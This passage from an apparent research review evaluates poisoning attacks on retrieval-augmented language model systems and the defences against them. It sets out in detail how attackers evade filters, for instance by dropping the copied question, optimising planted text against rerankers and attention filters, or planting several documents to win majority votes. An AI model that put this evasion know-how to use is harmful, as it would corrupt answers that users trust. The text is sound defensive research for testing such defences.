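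Refusals also make scores harder to interpret, because they lower the ASR. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that none of the papers it reviews report how often the defence refuses, although some report accuracy, which reveals refusals indirectly. It also cites M. Zou and others (2026), who argue that equal success rates can hide very different consequences. For example, a wrong release date for a film and a wrong load limit for a beam each count as one success.

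Scores also depend on how many passages the attacker plants. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for a large gap between the retrieval scores of the top results. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, the detector caught 59 of the 60 outputs that contained the attacker's answer, at a false-positive rate of about 1%. With five, it caught none of 96 such outputs. One planted passage that closely matches the question stands out from the legitimate ones, but five fill the whole list and leave no gap. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46, so a different threshold would not have helped. TrustRAG's first stage, by contrast, is weakest against a single planted passage. A benchmark with a fixed number of planted passages would therefore favour one of these methods over the other, regardless of which is better overall.

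Dahal and Xiong adapted the released code for RobustRAG and TrustRAG to a common set-up, so their figures don't measure the original systems exactly. Small software details can also affect the results. An early version of their code saved only the first line of each answer from the keyword method, which reduced the number of apparent successes on HotpotQA from 60 to 23.

### A new attack by someone who doesn't know the defence

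If a benchmark measured a defence's general strength, its scores would also predict how well the defence handles attacks developed after the benchmark was made. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) introduces a new attack that can test this. It assumes an attacker who can plant one document of at most 100 words and knows the question and its correct answer, but has no access to the retriever or the generator. The attacker also doesn't know which defence is installed, if any, so the attack isn't adaptive. The planted document names the correct answer and dismisses it as a mistake, whereas earlier one-document attacks usually avoid that answer or mention it only indirectly.

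They tested it on 100 questions from each of three datasets, using only questions the system answered correctly before the attack. The table gives ASRs on Natural Questions for three of the six generators they tested with defences. In each cell, the first figure is for a single PoisonedRAG document and the second for DenialRAG.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% / 89% | 49% / 84% | 55% / 69% |
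| Rewording the question | 60% / 78% | 48% / 76% | 50% / 55% |
| InstructRAG | 61% / 86% | 21% / 46% | 14% / 19% |
| TrustRAG | 63% / 53% | 43% / 48% | 50% / 36% |
| RobustRAG | 18% / 17% | 13% / 12% | 21% / 15% |
| AstuteRAG | 42% / 77% | 21% / 33% | 9% / 8% |

Results against PoisonedRAG, the older attack, predict results against DenialRAG well for RobustRAG and badly for some of the other defences. With Mistral-7B, AstuteRAG's ASR was 42% under PoisonedRAG and 77% under DenialRAG. AstuteRAG and InstructRAG ask the generator to weigh the documents, so a document that explains away the correct answer can influence the result. RobustRAG limits each document's effect whatever it contains, which probably explains why the change of attack made so little difference. RobustRAG did worse on HotpotQA, where DenialRAG succeeded between 10% and 42% of the time, depending on the generator.

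The generator matters as much as the attack. AstuteRAG reduced DenialRAG's success rate to 8% with GPT-5.2, but with DeepSeek-V4 the rate was 62%, slightly higher than without a defence. Newer attacks are also not always stronger. Without a defence, DenialRAG succeeded on 44% of Natural Questions targets with GPT-5.5, while the older CorruptRAG, which presents the false answer as an update, succeeded on 76%.

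Zhurekbay and colleagues measured a much higher ASR for TrustRAG than its own paper did. With one PoisonedRAG document, Natural Questions and Llama-3.1-8B, they found an ASR of 47%, whereas Zhou and colleagues had reported 9%. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. In a very similar test, Dahal and Xiong found that the false answer appeared in 46% of TrustRAG's outputs but that only 7% endorsed it. Much of the apparent failure may therefore be answers that mention the false claim and reject it, although the two versions of TrustRAG may also have differed. The same doubt applies to DenialRAG's success rates, perhaps more strongly, because its document prompts the generator to discuss both answers. Zhurekbay and colleagues report only ASRs for the defended systems, so their results don't show how many of the remaining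 answers were correct.

DenialRAG also puts the target question at the front of its document. None of the five defences looks directly for a copied question, but a filter that did would probably catch the document. DenialRAG is therefore a new test of how generators handle a false argument, but not of filters that rely on the copied question.

### Known attacks as a minimum

Tests with known attacks still have uses despite these problems. They can rule out weak defences such as the perplexity filter. Even Kumar and Sahaym relied on such tests for their criticism, finding RAGuard's weakness by deleting one sentence from published documents.

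Testers can also make the tests more demanding without studying the defence, by running the same attack with and without the question, at more than one length, and with one planted document as well as five. For each version, Kumar and Sahaym recommend reporting the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice. They also ask testers to check that the system still retrieves the edited documents and that these still make the false claim. Testers can then compare the answers to each question with and without the defence, as Dahal and Xiong do, to see whether the answers improved.

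If a defence fails against any of these versions, an attacker could find the weakness by accident. Passing them all is a reasonable minimum, but Kumar and Sahaym warn that withstanding their own set of edits does not certify a defence against anything else.

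## What happens when the attacker adapts, and what adapting costs

Kumar and Sahaym tested every filter with the same edits. An attacker who has read a filter's specification can instead choose the edit that the filter handles worst. Researchers have attacked several RAG defences this way, and the work ranged from leaving out one sentence to five hours of computation for a single question.

### Two formatting changes

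TriShieldRAG, by Mohanty and colleagues, has three layers of filters that examine different things. The idea is that an attacker can study and defeat one filter but will struggle to defeat all three.

The first layer screens documents one at a time. It gives each document three scores between 0 and 1:

- The repetition score rises if the document uses few different words, or if one word makes up more than 12% of it.
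- The pattern score is the sum of 0.5 if the document contains the target question word for word, 0.4 if it is short and includes a question-like sentence, and 0.3 if it uses stock phrases such as "verified records", up to a maximum of 1.
- The outlier score measures how far the document's embedding lies from the average embedding of the store.

The screen blocks a document if its repetition score, its pattern score or a weighted average reaches 0.5. The average puts 70% of the weight on the outlier score and 30% on the higher of the other two. Mohanty and colleagues intend the screen for documents entering the store, but nobody knows the target question at that point. A real system would have to look for the question after retrieval or use a list of expected questions.

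The second layer ranks the remaining documents by trust:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance.

Provenance is 1 for an approved source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one marked untrusted. Consistency is the share of the document's words that also appear in the other retrieved documents, and relevance is the retriever's score. The system drops documents with a trust score below 0.35.

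In the third layer, three language models (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer the question from the same documents. If agreement among them is below 66%, the system discards the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and accepts the result of a second vote. A question can therefore take six model calls instead of one.

Mohanty and colleagues first ran the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, planting five documents for each of 100 questions. They then removed the copied question from the front of each document and replaced the title, which had also been the question, with an ordinary one taken from the document's text. The false claims stayed the same, and the attacker did no optimisation and never queried the system. The table gives the average ASR over three or four runs.

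| | Natural Questions, original attack | Natural Questions, edited | HotpotQA, original attack | HotpotQA, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79% | 56% | 89% | 86% |
| TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% | 10% | 85% |

The screen provided nearly all of the protection against the original attack, blocking planted documents for 99 of the 100 Natural Questions targets. It relied on a single feature, the copied question, which gave each document a pattern score of exactly 0.5, the threshold for blocking. If the rule had been "above 0.5" rather than "0.5 or above", the screen would have blocked none of them.

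Without the question, the pattern score was zero and no document scored above 0.31. Before measuring any answers, Mohanty and colleagues confirmed this with a program that would have stopped the experiment if the screen had blocked even one document. All 500 documents passed, as did 500 more from each of two other datasets.

They conclude that on Natural Questions the defence is worse than no defence, since the edited documents succeeded 62% of the time with it and 56% without. This is true only of the edited documents, which nobody would use against an undefended system, because the edits lower the success rate there from 79% to 56%, probably by making the documents rank lower. If attackers use whichever version works better, they succeed on 79% of questions without TriShieldRAG and 62% with it. On HotpotQA the figures are 89% and 85%. The defence therefore reduces the attack's success rate,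 but by far less than the original test suggested. A plain check for copied questions might have done slightly better on Natural Questions, because it would have stopped the original documents and left the edited ones at 56%.

The difference between 62% and 56% is also uncertain, because every run used the same 100 questions and the gap did not appear on HotpotQA.

The other two layers had little to do until the screen failed, and then they did not help. For example, an honest document from an unknown source, with consistency and relevance both at 0.6, would have a trust score of 0.555. Planted documents that repeat one claim share more of their words, so one of them might have a consistency of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.7. If it also came from an unknown source, its trust score would be 0.68, and it would rank above the honest document. In the experiments the planted documents carried an "untrusted"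 label, which would reduce this score to 0.50, still well above the cut-off. Mohanty and colleagues admit that the label is unrealistic, because a system that could apply it would already know which documents were planted.

When the three models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted documents, which by then were often the legitimate ones. On several questions Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out that the evidence was contradictory, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

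The outlier score did not affect these results, because the software never calculated the store's average embedding. A working version might have caught some of the edited documents, but a false statement about a film is probably no further from the average embedding of a general-purpose store than a true statement about the same film.

### Retrieval that also counts keywords

Edits as simple as these do not defeat every defence. Hybrid retrieval, which many search systems already use for better results, combines the similarity of embeddings with BM25, a standard score for how many of the question's words a document contains. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested it as a defence. With both scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a document's total is

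α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score.

The attack in these tests plants a pair of documents. One contains harmful instructions, for example on getting round a login system, and the other is mostly ordinary text that helps connect those instructions to the subject. A gradient-guided search changes up to 15% of the words or word parts in each document to bring its embedding closer to the target. Thornton planted the pairs among 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about computer security. With embeddings alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks. With hybrid retrieval, no attack got both documents into the top five, whether α was 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. The search brings the embedding closer to the target without adding the question's words, so the keyword score pushes the documents down the list.

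Thornton then adapted the attack in two ways. Inserting keywords failed in all 25 combinations of keyword density and α. A joint search that rewarded keyword overlap and embedding similarity brought both documents into the top five every time. Carlini and Wagner's randomised image detector also withstood the first tailored attack but not a later one.

Thornton describes the joint attack as only 20% to 44% successful, but this figure is based on a stricter measure than the 38% for the original attack. Under the stricter measure, an attack succeeds only if the planted documents also stay hidden, meaning they appear for fewer than 30% of ordinary questions. The table separates the two measures.

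| Attack | Retrieval | Documents in the store | Both retrieved | Both retrieved and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Embeddings only | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Gradient search | Hybrid | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Joint search | Hybrid | 2,000 | 100% | 20% to 44% |

By either measure, the joint attack on hybrid retrieval did better than the original attack on embeddings alone. But Thornton tested the joint attack on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where there was much less competition for the top five places, and did not run it against embeddings alone in the same store, so the comparison doesn't show that hybrid retrieval is weaker. Still, the results give little support to the claim that hybrid retrieval is significantly harder to attack for someone who knows about it.

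The results don't clearly support Thornton's recommended α of 0.5 or less either. All three values tested stopped the original attack, but the joint attack succeeded least often at 0.7, with 5 hidden successes out of 25, compared with 9 at 0.5 and 11 at 0.3. A lower α gives keywords more weight, which seems to help an attacker who supplies them, although differences this small could be due to chance.

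The protection also depended on the collection. In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, the unadapted attack brought both documents into the top five in all 25 attempts, with or without keywords. Thornton counts these attempts as failures because the documents also appeared for nearly all the ordinary questions, though they would be successes for an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed.

Hybrid retrieval only slightly weakened another attack, even though that attack had not been adapted to it. The attack in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) starts from the passage that already ranks first for the target question and presumably contains many of the question's keywords. A search edits the passage to keep its embedding close to the question's and its text fluent, and a language model then adds a sentence with the false claim. Qian planted one such document for each of 3,452 questions from Natural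 Questions, in a store of 361,000 passages. The document reached the top ten for 85% of questions, and GPT-4 judged that the system endorsed the false answer for 58%. Hybrid retrieval reduced these figures only to 79% and 52%. The fall from 38% to zero in Thornton's test was therefore probably due as much to the attack's neglect of keywords as to the strength of the defence.

### Adapting to a reranker

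Qian also tested a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each retrieved document together and reorders the list. A high score is harder to get from a reranker than from a comparison of two separate embeddings. To adapt, Qian added the reranker's score to what the attack's search optimised, and did the same for keywords when the system also used them.

| Defence | Attack | Planted document in the top ten | ASR | Time per document |
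|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 84.6% | 57.5% | 15 minutes |
| Reranker | Original | 73.2% | 46.8% | 15 minutes |
| Reranker | Adapted | 79.4% | 51.2% | 42 minutes |
| Hybrid retrieval and reranker | Original | 67.3% | 41.5% | 15 minutes |
| Hybrid retrieval and reranker | Adapted | 71.6% | 44.1% | 51 minutes |

The reranker reduced the attack success rate by 10.7 points, and the adapted attack recovered 4.4 of them. Combined with keywords, the reranker reduced it by 16 points, and the adapted attack recovered only 2.6. Each added requirement leaves the attacker fewer texts that meet them all. The adapted documents were slightly less fluent.

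In these tests, the attacker had one advantage, a reranker from the same family as the defender's. But the tests covered only the smallest of three rerankers. The two larger ones kept more of the original attack documents out of the top ten, and Qian leaves adaptive attacks on them to future work. There is also no adaptive result for the strongest combination, which adds a majority vote over isolated passages, as in RobustRAG. This combination reduced the original attack's ASR to 21%, but made responses take 11 times as long.

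Adapting to a perplexity filter was much easier. The search rejects any text with a perplexity above 50, and a separate filter with the same threshold caught only 9% of the finished documents. The same filter caught 94% of the documents from Joint-GCG, an older attack that has no perplexity limit.

### A filter based on attention

Copying the question into a planted document helps it rank, but isn't essential. An attacker would find it harder to give up influence over the answer. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) base a defence on this in *Through the Stealth Lens*. They reason that if one passage out of ten changes the answer, the model must have relied on it more than on the others.

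They estimate this reliance from attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. For each retrieved passage, they add up the attention weights from the answer's words to the passage, counting either all of the passage's tokens or only the 5 or 10 that receive the most attention. Counting only the top tokens prevents long passages from scoring highly merely because they are long. They then divide each passage's sum by the total for all the passages to get its percentage share of the attention.

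The filter, called the AV Filter, works as follows:

1. It sorts the passages by attention, because models tend to pay more attention to text near the end of the input.
2. It calculates the variance of the shares, which is their average squared distance from the mean.
3. If the variance is above a threshold, it removes the passage with the largest share and repeats the calculation.
4. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many passages as the defender assumes the attacker could have planted.

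In the main tests, the variance threshold was 26.2. If one of ten passages receives 28% of the attention and the other nine receive 8% each, the mean is 10% and the variance is (18² + 9 × 2²)/10 = 36. This is above the threshold, so the filter removes the first passage. When the other nine have equal shares, a planted passage can receive up to about 25% of the attention without being removed, which is two and a half times an equal share. Real passages never share attention equally, so the attacker's limit is usually lower.

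Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at one standard deviation above the average variance of clean results. At that level the filter removed a passage from between 9% and 36% of clean result lists, depending on the model and dataset. Losing one honest passage out of ten usually does little harm, and accuracy without an attack fell by about 4 to 6 points on average.

The filter worked well against most existing attacks when one passage in ten was planted. With Llama 2 on RealtimeQA, for example, it reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 88% to 5%, and that of PoisonedRAG's false text from 17% to 7%. It was less effective against CorruptRAG, whose success rate fell only from 63% to 39%. These results come from counting all the tokens in each passage.

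### A game between attacker and defender

Choudhary and colleagues also define what it would mean for an attack to be undetectable, using a game modelled on the ones in cryptography:

1. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves passages from the clean store.
2. The attacker, who knows the system and the store, writes planted passages within a budget. The arbiter adds them to the store and retrieves again.
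3. The arbiter gives the defender both lists in random order, and the defender guesses which one contains planted passages.

A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The defender's advantage is

|probability of winning − 1/2|,

and an attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with a realistic amount of computation has an advantage greater than τ. A perfectly stealthy attack has a τ of zero.

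Their own defender picks the list with the higher variance in attention. It won 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28. This average covers only prompt injection and PoisonedRAG's false text, and only the cases in which those attacks had fooled the undefended system. The defender won 99% of the time in some settings but only 41% in one, which is worse than guessing.

The game is easier than the filter's real task because the defender can compare the poisoned list with a clean one for the same question, while a deployed filter has only one list. If the clean list has a variance of 12 and the poisoned one 20, the defender wins, but a filter with a threshold of 26.2 lets the poisoned list through. For another question, the clean list might have a variance of 30, perhaps because only one passage contains the answer, and the filter would remove that passage.

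A high win rate also shows only that these attacks are not stealthy. Showing that poisoning can always be detected would require a defender who wins against every successful attack, including those not yet written. Choudhary and colleagues argue that an attack must trade stealth for effectiveness, but they do not prove it, and they acknowledge that attention is only a rough indicator of what influenced an answer. They also leave open whether an attacker could hide the influence so well that finding it would take too much computation. Encryption hides messages in a similar way, since the ciphertext contains the whole message but nobody can read it in a reasonable time without the key.

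### Trying to evade the attention filter

To test the filter, Choudhary and colleagues gave the attacker the model, the question and the exact text of the other retrieved passages. Starting from a PoisonedRAG passage, they searched for wording that kept the false answer likely while spreading the model's attention more evenly. These aims conflict, because deleting the words that name the false answer reduces the attention the passage receives but also makes the false answer less likely. They used two search methods from jailbreak research, each for 100 steps, on 20 questions from each dataset.

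| Model | Search method | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA, short answer | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | GCG | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | AutoDAN | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | AutoDAN | 20% | 15% | 25% |

The highest ASR, 35%, is 7 successes in 20, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 57%. Because it is the highest of twelve results, it is also probably due partly to luck. The average is 22%.

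Other features of the test make the figures hard to interpret. Choudhary and colleagues mostly chose questions on which the original attack had fooled the undefended system, so the percentages don't apply to questions in general. They also don't report how often the unadapted passages got past the filter on the same 20 questions, so it isn't clear how much the adaptation added. They report the two search methods separately, but an attacker could run both and keep the better passage. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, that attacker would succeed on between 35% and 60% of the questions, depending on how many questions both methods succeed on.

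The ASR also understates the damage. With Llama 2 on Natural Questions, the GCG search produced the attacker's answer for only 2 of the 20 questions, but the system answered only 3 correctly. For the other 15, it gave neither the attacker's answer nor the correct one, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop the system from working.

The searches were slow, averaging between 1.7 and 5.2 hours per question depending on the model, dataset and method. In the slowest setting, 20 questions took 4.3 days on a single high-end processor. The paper's main text gives 10,000 seconds as the maximum, but its appendix lists an average of 18,617 seconds for that setting.

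### What the costs show

The next table compares the attackers. Its last three columns give the ASR without the defence, with the defence before the attacker adapted, and with the defence after the attacker adapted. The AV Filter's figures are for PoisonedRAG's false text with Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, and the last figure comes from the selected questions.

| Defence | What the attacker needs | Work | No defence | Before adapting | After adapting |
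|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriShieldRAG, Natural Questions | The screen's specification | Two edits | 79% | 1% | 62% |
| TriShieldRAG, HotpotQA | The screen's specification | Two edits | 89% | 10% | 85% |
| Reranker | The retriever and a similar reranker | 42 minutes per document | 58% | 47% | 51% |
| Hybrid retrieval and reranker | The same, plus keyword scores | 51 minutes per document | 58% | 42% | 44% |
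| AV Filter | The model, the filter and the other passages | 1.7 to 5.2 hours per question | 6% to 30% | 4% to 13% | 10% to 35% |

A small gain from adapting doesn't mean that a defence is strong. Qian's attacker gained only four points against the reranker, but the reranker had barely weakened the original attack. The adapted attack kept 89% of its undefended success rate. Against TriShieldRAG on Natural Questions, the attacker gained 61 points by adapting but kept a smaller share, 78%. The share kept after adapting matters more than the gain, although these percentages are only roughly comparable because the data, generators and ways of judging success differ.

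Choudhary and colleagues consider their adaptive attacks an extreme limit rather than a practical threat, because each passage takes hours to optimise and the attacker needs extensive access. Their view has some merit, since the optimisation depends on the exact passages that accompany the planted one, and web search results change. Attackers also would not run it for thousands of questions of little value.

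However, five hours is not long for an attack on one valuable question. Assuming the processor rents for $3 an hour, the slowest search would cost about $16. The access an attacker needs may also be easier to get than it sounds. If a system searches the public web, the attacker can run the same search and read the same passages. When Choudhary and colleagues defended GPT-4o, whose attention weights are secret, they calculated attention with Mistral-7B, which anyone can download. An attacker would still have to fool GPT-4o itself without access to its weights, and the researchers' adaptive tests don't cover that case.

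A more basic problem is that these hours are only an upper limit on the time needed to defeat the filter, because someone may find a faster attack. In TriShieldRAG, leaving out the question was enough to evade the screen. If Mohanty and colleagues had tried only an optimised attack, they might have reported that evading it took hours.

Attackers may not need the two searches to get past the AV Filter. With Llama 2 on the short-answer RealtimeQA questions, CorruptRAG succeeded 39% of the time against the filter without any adaptation, compared with 30% and 20% for the searches. The samples differ, but the search-based attack was clearly not the strongest available in that setting. Attackers could also plant a second passage. In the main tests the filter could remove at most one passage out of ten, so at least one of the two would remain. *InceptionRAG* (2026) plants two in ten and leads the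 model to infer the false answer instead of stating it, which may draw less attention to particular words. It reports the highest success rate of four attacks in most settings, in tests against the AV Filter and four other defences.

Still, the AV Filter relies on a better kind of evidence than TriShieldRAG's screen. Attackers who left out the copied question lost 23 points on Natural Questions but only 3 on HotpotQA, where the false claims ranked well without it. They could not leave out everything that draws the model's attention without abandoning the attack. How much attackers must give up to evade a filter is probably a more lasting measure of its strength than how many hours they spend, because faster processors and better search methods reduce the hours.

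An attacker's knowledge can matter as much as computation. In a small case study, Thornton planted documents in a store of 156,777 pages of product documentation from a security company. Documents optimised for other collections failed in all three scenarios, but those optimised with the store's own embedding model ranked first or second in each. Quan and colleagues ran adaptive attacks without access to RAGSentinel's encoder, and these also gained little. For this reason, Thornton suggests that defenders use uncommon embedding models, but an attacker who can plant several documents could optimise each one for a different model.

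### Newer models

Most of these adaptive tests used old generators. Qian used Llama 2, and Choudhary and colleagues used Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. Mohanty and colleagues used a panel of three models. The smallest, Llama 3.2, dates from 2024, and they don't state which version of Claude they included. Thornton's adaptive tests measured only retrieval.

Thornton did test newer models in a separate experiment without adaptation, placing the two planted documents and five ordinary ones directly in the model's input for each of 15 scenarios. The output contained the harmful instructions in 7 cases with GPT-5.3, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. With so few scenarios, the true rate for GPT-5.3 could be from about 25% to 70%. The count also relied on matching words and patterns, so it may be too high. A second model, acting as judge, found a safety violation in only one of Claude's 15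 replies. Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests of recent generators weren't adaptive either.

Newer generators could change these results, since a model that knows more may reject a false claim that Llama 2 accepted. The slow searches also need the model's weights, so an attacker targeting a closed model would have to optimise the passage on an open one and hope that it still works. The least demanding attack, the 500 edited documents, would pass TriShieldRAG's screen with any generator, because the screen doesn't use a language model.

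## Do the assumptions behind the guarantees hold?

Attackers can't defeat a proven guarantee while its assumptions hold, so a well-informed attacker will try to break those assumptions. RobustRAG's certificate, like most of the later ones, assumes that planted documents are a minority of those retrieved. Any system that checks several models or documents against one another also assumes that they aren't all wrong for the same reason. A correct answer can win a vote only if enough genuine documents support it.

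### How much of the list an attacker controls

Whether planted documents stay in the minority depends largely on the set-up. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, the attacker planted five documents per question, the retriever returned five, and nearly all of those were planted. None of the theorems covers that case. Choudhary and colleagues followed Xiang and colleagues in using ten search results, one of them planted. But they inserted the planted passage directly, so their tests don't show how many places a real attacker could take up. They defend the ratio by citing the cost of writing and maintaining many pages that rank well. If all five documents from the first set-up ranked in the top ten, they would fill half the list, which is too many for a majority vote.

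A better voting rule doesn't help once the attacker has a majority. Suppose seven documents name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI and three name Sam Altman. A rule that trusted the smaller group would be right if the seven were planted, but an attacker could then beat it by planting three documents among seven honest ones. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee robustness against a majority without an outside source of truth. RAGShield's list of authorised publishers is one such source.

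Keeping the attacker's documents in the minority isn't enough either if one model reads all the documents together. Mohanty and colleagues cite a test by Zou and colleagues in which the system retrieved 50 documents. At most five of them were planted, yet the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

Defenders can try to keep planted documents in the minority instead of assuming they will be. Mohanty and colleagues suggest limiting how many retrieved documents may come from one source. Five planted pages on one site would then take up only one or two places, although an attacker with accounts on several sites could still take more.

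### When a consistency score starts to favour poison

TriShieldRAG's second layer gives a document a higher consistency score if more of its words also appear in the other retrieved documents. Mohanty and colleagues first reasoned that honest documents would score higher than planted ones until planted ones made up half of the retrieved list. They then varied the share of planted documents in lists of five and found the share at which planted documents began to score higher. This test used PoisonedRAG's released texts and 100 questions per corpus.

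| Corpus | Predicted boundary | Measured boundary | Honest documents' score with no poison | Most trusted document is planted, with four of five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.563 | 32% of questions |
| HotpotQA | 0.5 | 0.251 | 0.521 | 63% of questions |
| MS MARCO | 0.5 | 0.558 | 0.659 | 12% of questions |

Each boundary is the point between two measurements where the curves for planted and honest documents cross, because a list of five documents can't be 21.4% poisoned. Two planted documents out of five are enough to outscore the honest ones on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but three are needed on MS MARCO. The estimate for Natural Questions seems stable, since it was 20.9% on one half of the question set and 21.9% on the other.

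The prediction failed because it was based on the number of documents, whereas the score measures shared words. Two texts claiming that Cook runs OpenAI have more words in common than three independently written texts about Altman. MS MARCO is different because its honest passages are short web snippets full of stock phrases, so they resemble each other too.

Mohanty and colleagues had instead expected the MS MARCO boundary to be below 0.214. They also tried to calculate the boundaries from the average overlap within each group of documents, but the formula gave 0.459, 0.417 and 0.508, and they rejected it. A defender who relies on such a score therefore has to measure the boundary on their own collection. Even then, the measured boundary holds only for the planted texts in the test, and an attacker could probably lower it by giving the planted documents more words in common.

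The boundary of 0.214 is specific to this score and doesn't refute RobustRAG's theorem. In RobustRAG, each passage adds at most one vote to any answer, however many words it shares with other passages, so two planted passages among ten can add only two votes. The theorem also covers only questions on which the correct answer leads by enough votes, so it doesn't guarantee that every question is safe when the attacker controls a minority of the passages.

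### Documents that the search misses

The poison fraction can also rise even if the attacker does nothing. Comparing a question with millions of documents is slow, so large systems use an approximate index, which divides the documents into groups and searches only the closest ones. Recall is the share of the true top results that the index finds.

Suppose the full top-k would contain n planted documents and k − n honest ones. Planted documents are written to sit very close to the question, so assume that the index finds all of them. With recall r, it finds on average r(k − n) of the honest ones, and the poison fraction becomes

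n / (n + r(k − n)).

With perfect recall, the planted share of the retrieved documents is n/k, where n is the number of planted documents and k is the total. For one planted document among five and a recall of 0.72, the share is 1/(1 + 0.72 × 4), or 0.258. Mohanty and colleagues report 0.263, which would require a recall of about 0.70. Both values exceed the boundary of 0.214 for Natural Questions, so a single planted document could tip the consistency score if the operator had tuned the index only for speed.

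The recall of 0.72 comes from searching only one of the index's 6,550 groups. Searching 16 groups raised recall to 0.98. At that recall, the fraction is 0.203, barely above the 0.2 for a perfect search.

The formula treats each missed document as an empty place in the list, but a real index would normally fill that place with the next document it found. The list would still have five documents, one of them planted, so the poison fraction would stay at 0.2. But the replacement is less likely to answer the question, so the planted document would compete with fewer useful documents.

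### Keeping planted documents out of the results

Another approach is to change the retriever so that planted documents are rarely retrieved. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) propose two such methods in *RAGPart & RAGMask*. Both are aimed at an attacker who adds words to a document unrelated to the question to make it rank highly, as a dishonest seller might do with a product page.

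RAGPart splits each document into N fragments and embeds each one. For every possible combination of m fragments, it averages their embeddings and runs a separate search. With five fragments and combinations of three, there are ten searches. The documents that appear in the most result lists go to the generator. If the attacker's added words are in only one or two fragments, averaging should dilute them.

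The guarantee comes from counting mixes. Let b be the number of fragments that contain the added words, and C(N, m) the number of ways to choose m fragments from N. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a mix misleads the search only if it contains at least two such fragments. For one planted document, the defence then works if

C(N, m) − C(N − b, m) − b × C(N − b, m − 1) < ½ × C(N, m).

With N = 5, m = 3 and b = 2, three of the ten mixes contain both bad fragments, so the condition holds. With b = 3, seven of the ten contain at least two, so it fails. The limit also tightens as the attacker plants more documents. Fewer than a third of the mixes may be bad with two planted documents, and fewer than a quarter with three. Three bad mixes out of ten is within the limit for two planted documents but exceeds it for three, the number used per question in the experiments.

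The assumption about two fragments is the weakest part of the argument, because nothing in the method stops a single fragment from being close enough to the question to lift the average. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that this would take an unusually long embedding vector, which is hard to produce and easy to notice, but they don't test it. The analysis also assumes that without an attack all the searches return the same documents. If they return different documents, a planted document that appears in three lists out of ten can still reach the final list, as long as the genuine documents that appear more often don't fill it. Returning only one document would avoid this problem, but the system would often miss the answer.

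RAGMask has no such guarantee. It retrieves more documents than it needs, hides one short stretch of each document at a time, and measures how far that document's similarity to the question falls. It deletes any stretch that accounts for too much of the similarity, then ranks the documents again.

The table gives results for Natural Questions with the Contriever retriever, using RAGPart with five fragments and mixes of three. An attack succeeds here if the retriever returns at least one planted document, whatever the model then answers.

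| | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that searches for effective words | 87% | 0% | 7% |
| Same attack, with the words spread through the document | 85% | 4% | 9% |
| Attack that copies the question | 78% | 3% | 4% |
| AdvRAGgen, a model trained to paraphrase | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| Questions with a correct document retrieved, no attack | 78% | 54% | 69% |

Both defences keep out most of the planted documents, but they also lose correct ones. RAGPart lowers the share of questions for which a correct document is found from 78% to 54%, and from 55% to 18% with another retriever, ANCE. This leaves fewer honest documents to outvote any planted one that gets through. RAGMask loses fewer correct documents, but that result comes from hiding one token at a time, while its attack results come from hiding ten, so no single version of it has both.

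Its threshold involves the same trade-off. On a set of financial questions, a strict threshold reduced AdvRAGgen's success from 95% to 7%, but also reduced the share of questions with a correct document from 74% to 66%. A looser threshold kept that share at 74% but let the attack succeed 49% of the time.

None of these attacks was adaptive. Pathmanathan and colleagues built AdvRAGgen to test their defences, but they trained it only to keep a document's meaning, bring the document closer to the question and avoid copying the question, without feedback from RAGPart or RAGMask. The attacks that spread the added words through a document came closer to targeting RAGPart, and may have affected more than two of the five fragments. RAGPart stopped most of them, so its guarantee probably doesn't explain all of its success. But the search for effective words still targeted the ordinary retriever, and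 nobody has reported a search that targets the average of the fragments.

Attackers who want a false answer may not need to defeat either defence. A document that says Berlin is the capital of France is already about the capital of France, so it ranks highly without added words. Pathmanathan and colleagues accept that no defence at the retrieval stage can stop such a document, because a retriever measures only what a text is about. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, false claims without the copied question still made up about half of the results.

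### Three models with the same evidence

TriShieldRAG's last layer queries three language models from different companies and accepts an answer if two agree. This vote helps if the models make different mistakes. If each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong together only about 10% of the time. If they are always wrong on the same questions, that figure is 20%, the same as for one model.

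Mohanty and colleagues tested the panel by giving the system lists with a fixed number of planted documents, all of which passed the first layer. They ran each setting once on 100 Natural Questions targets.

| Planted documents out of five | ASR | Average agreement among models | Questions on which the system discarded an honest document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
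| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

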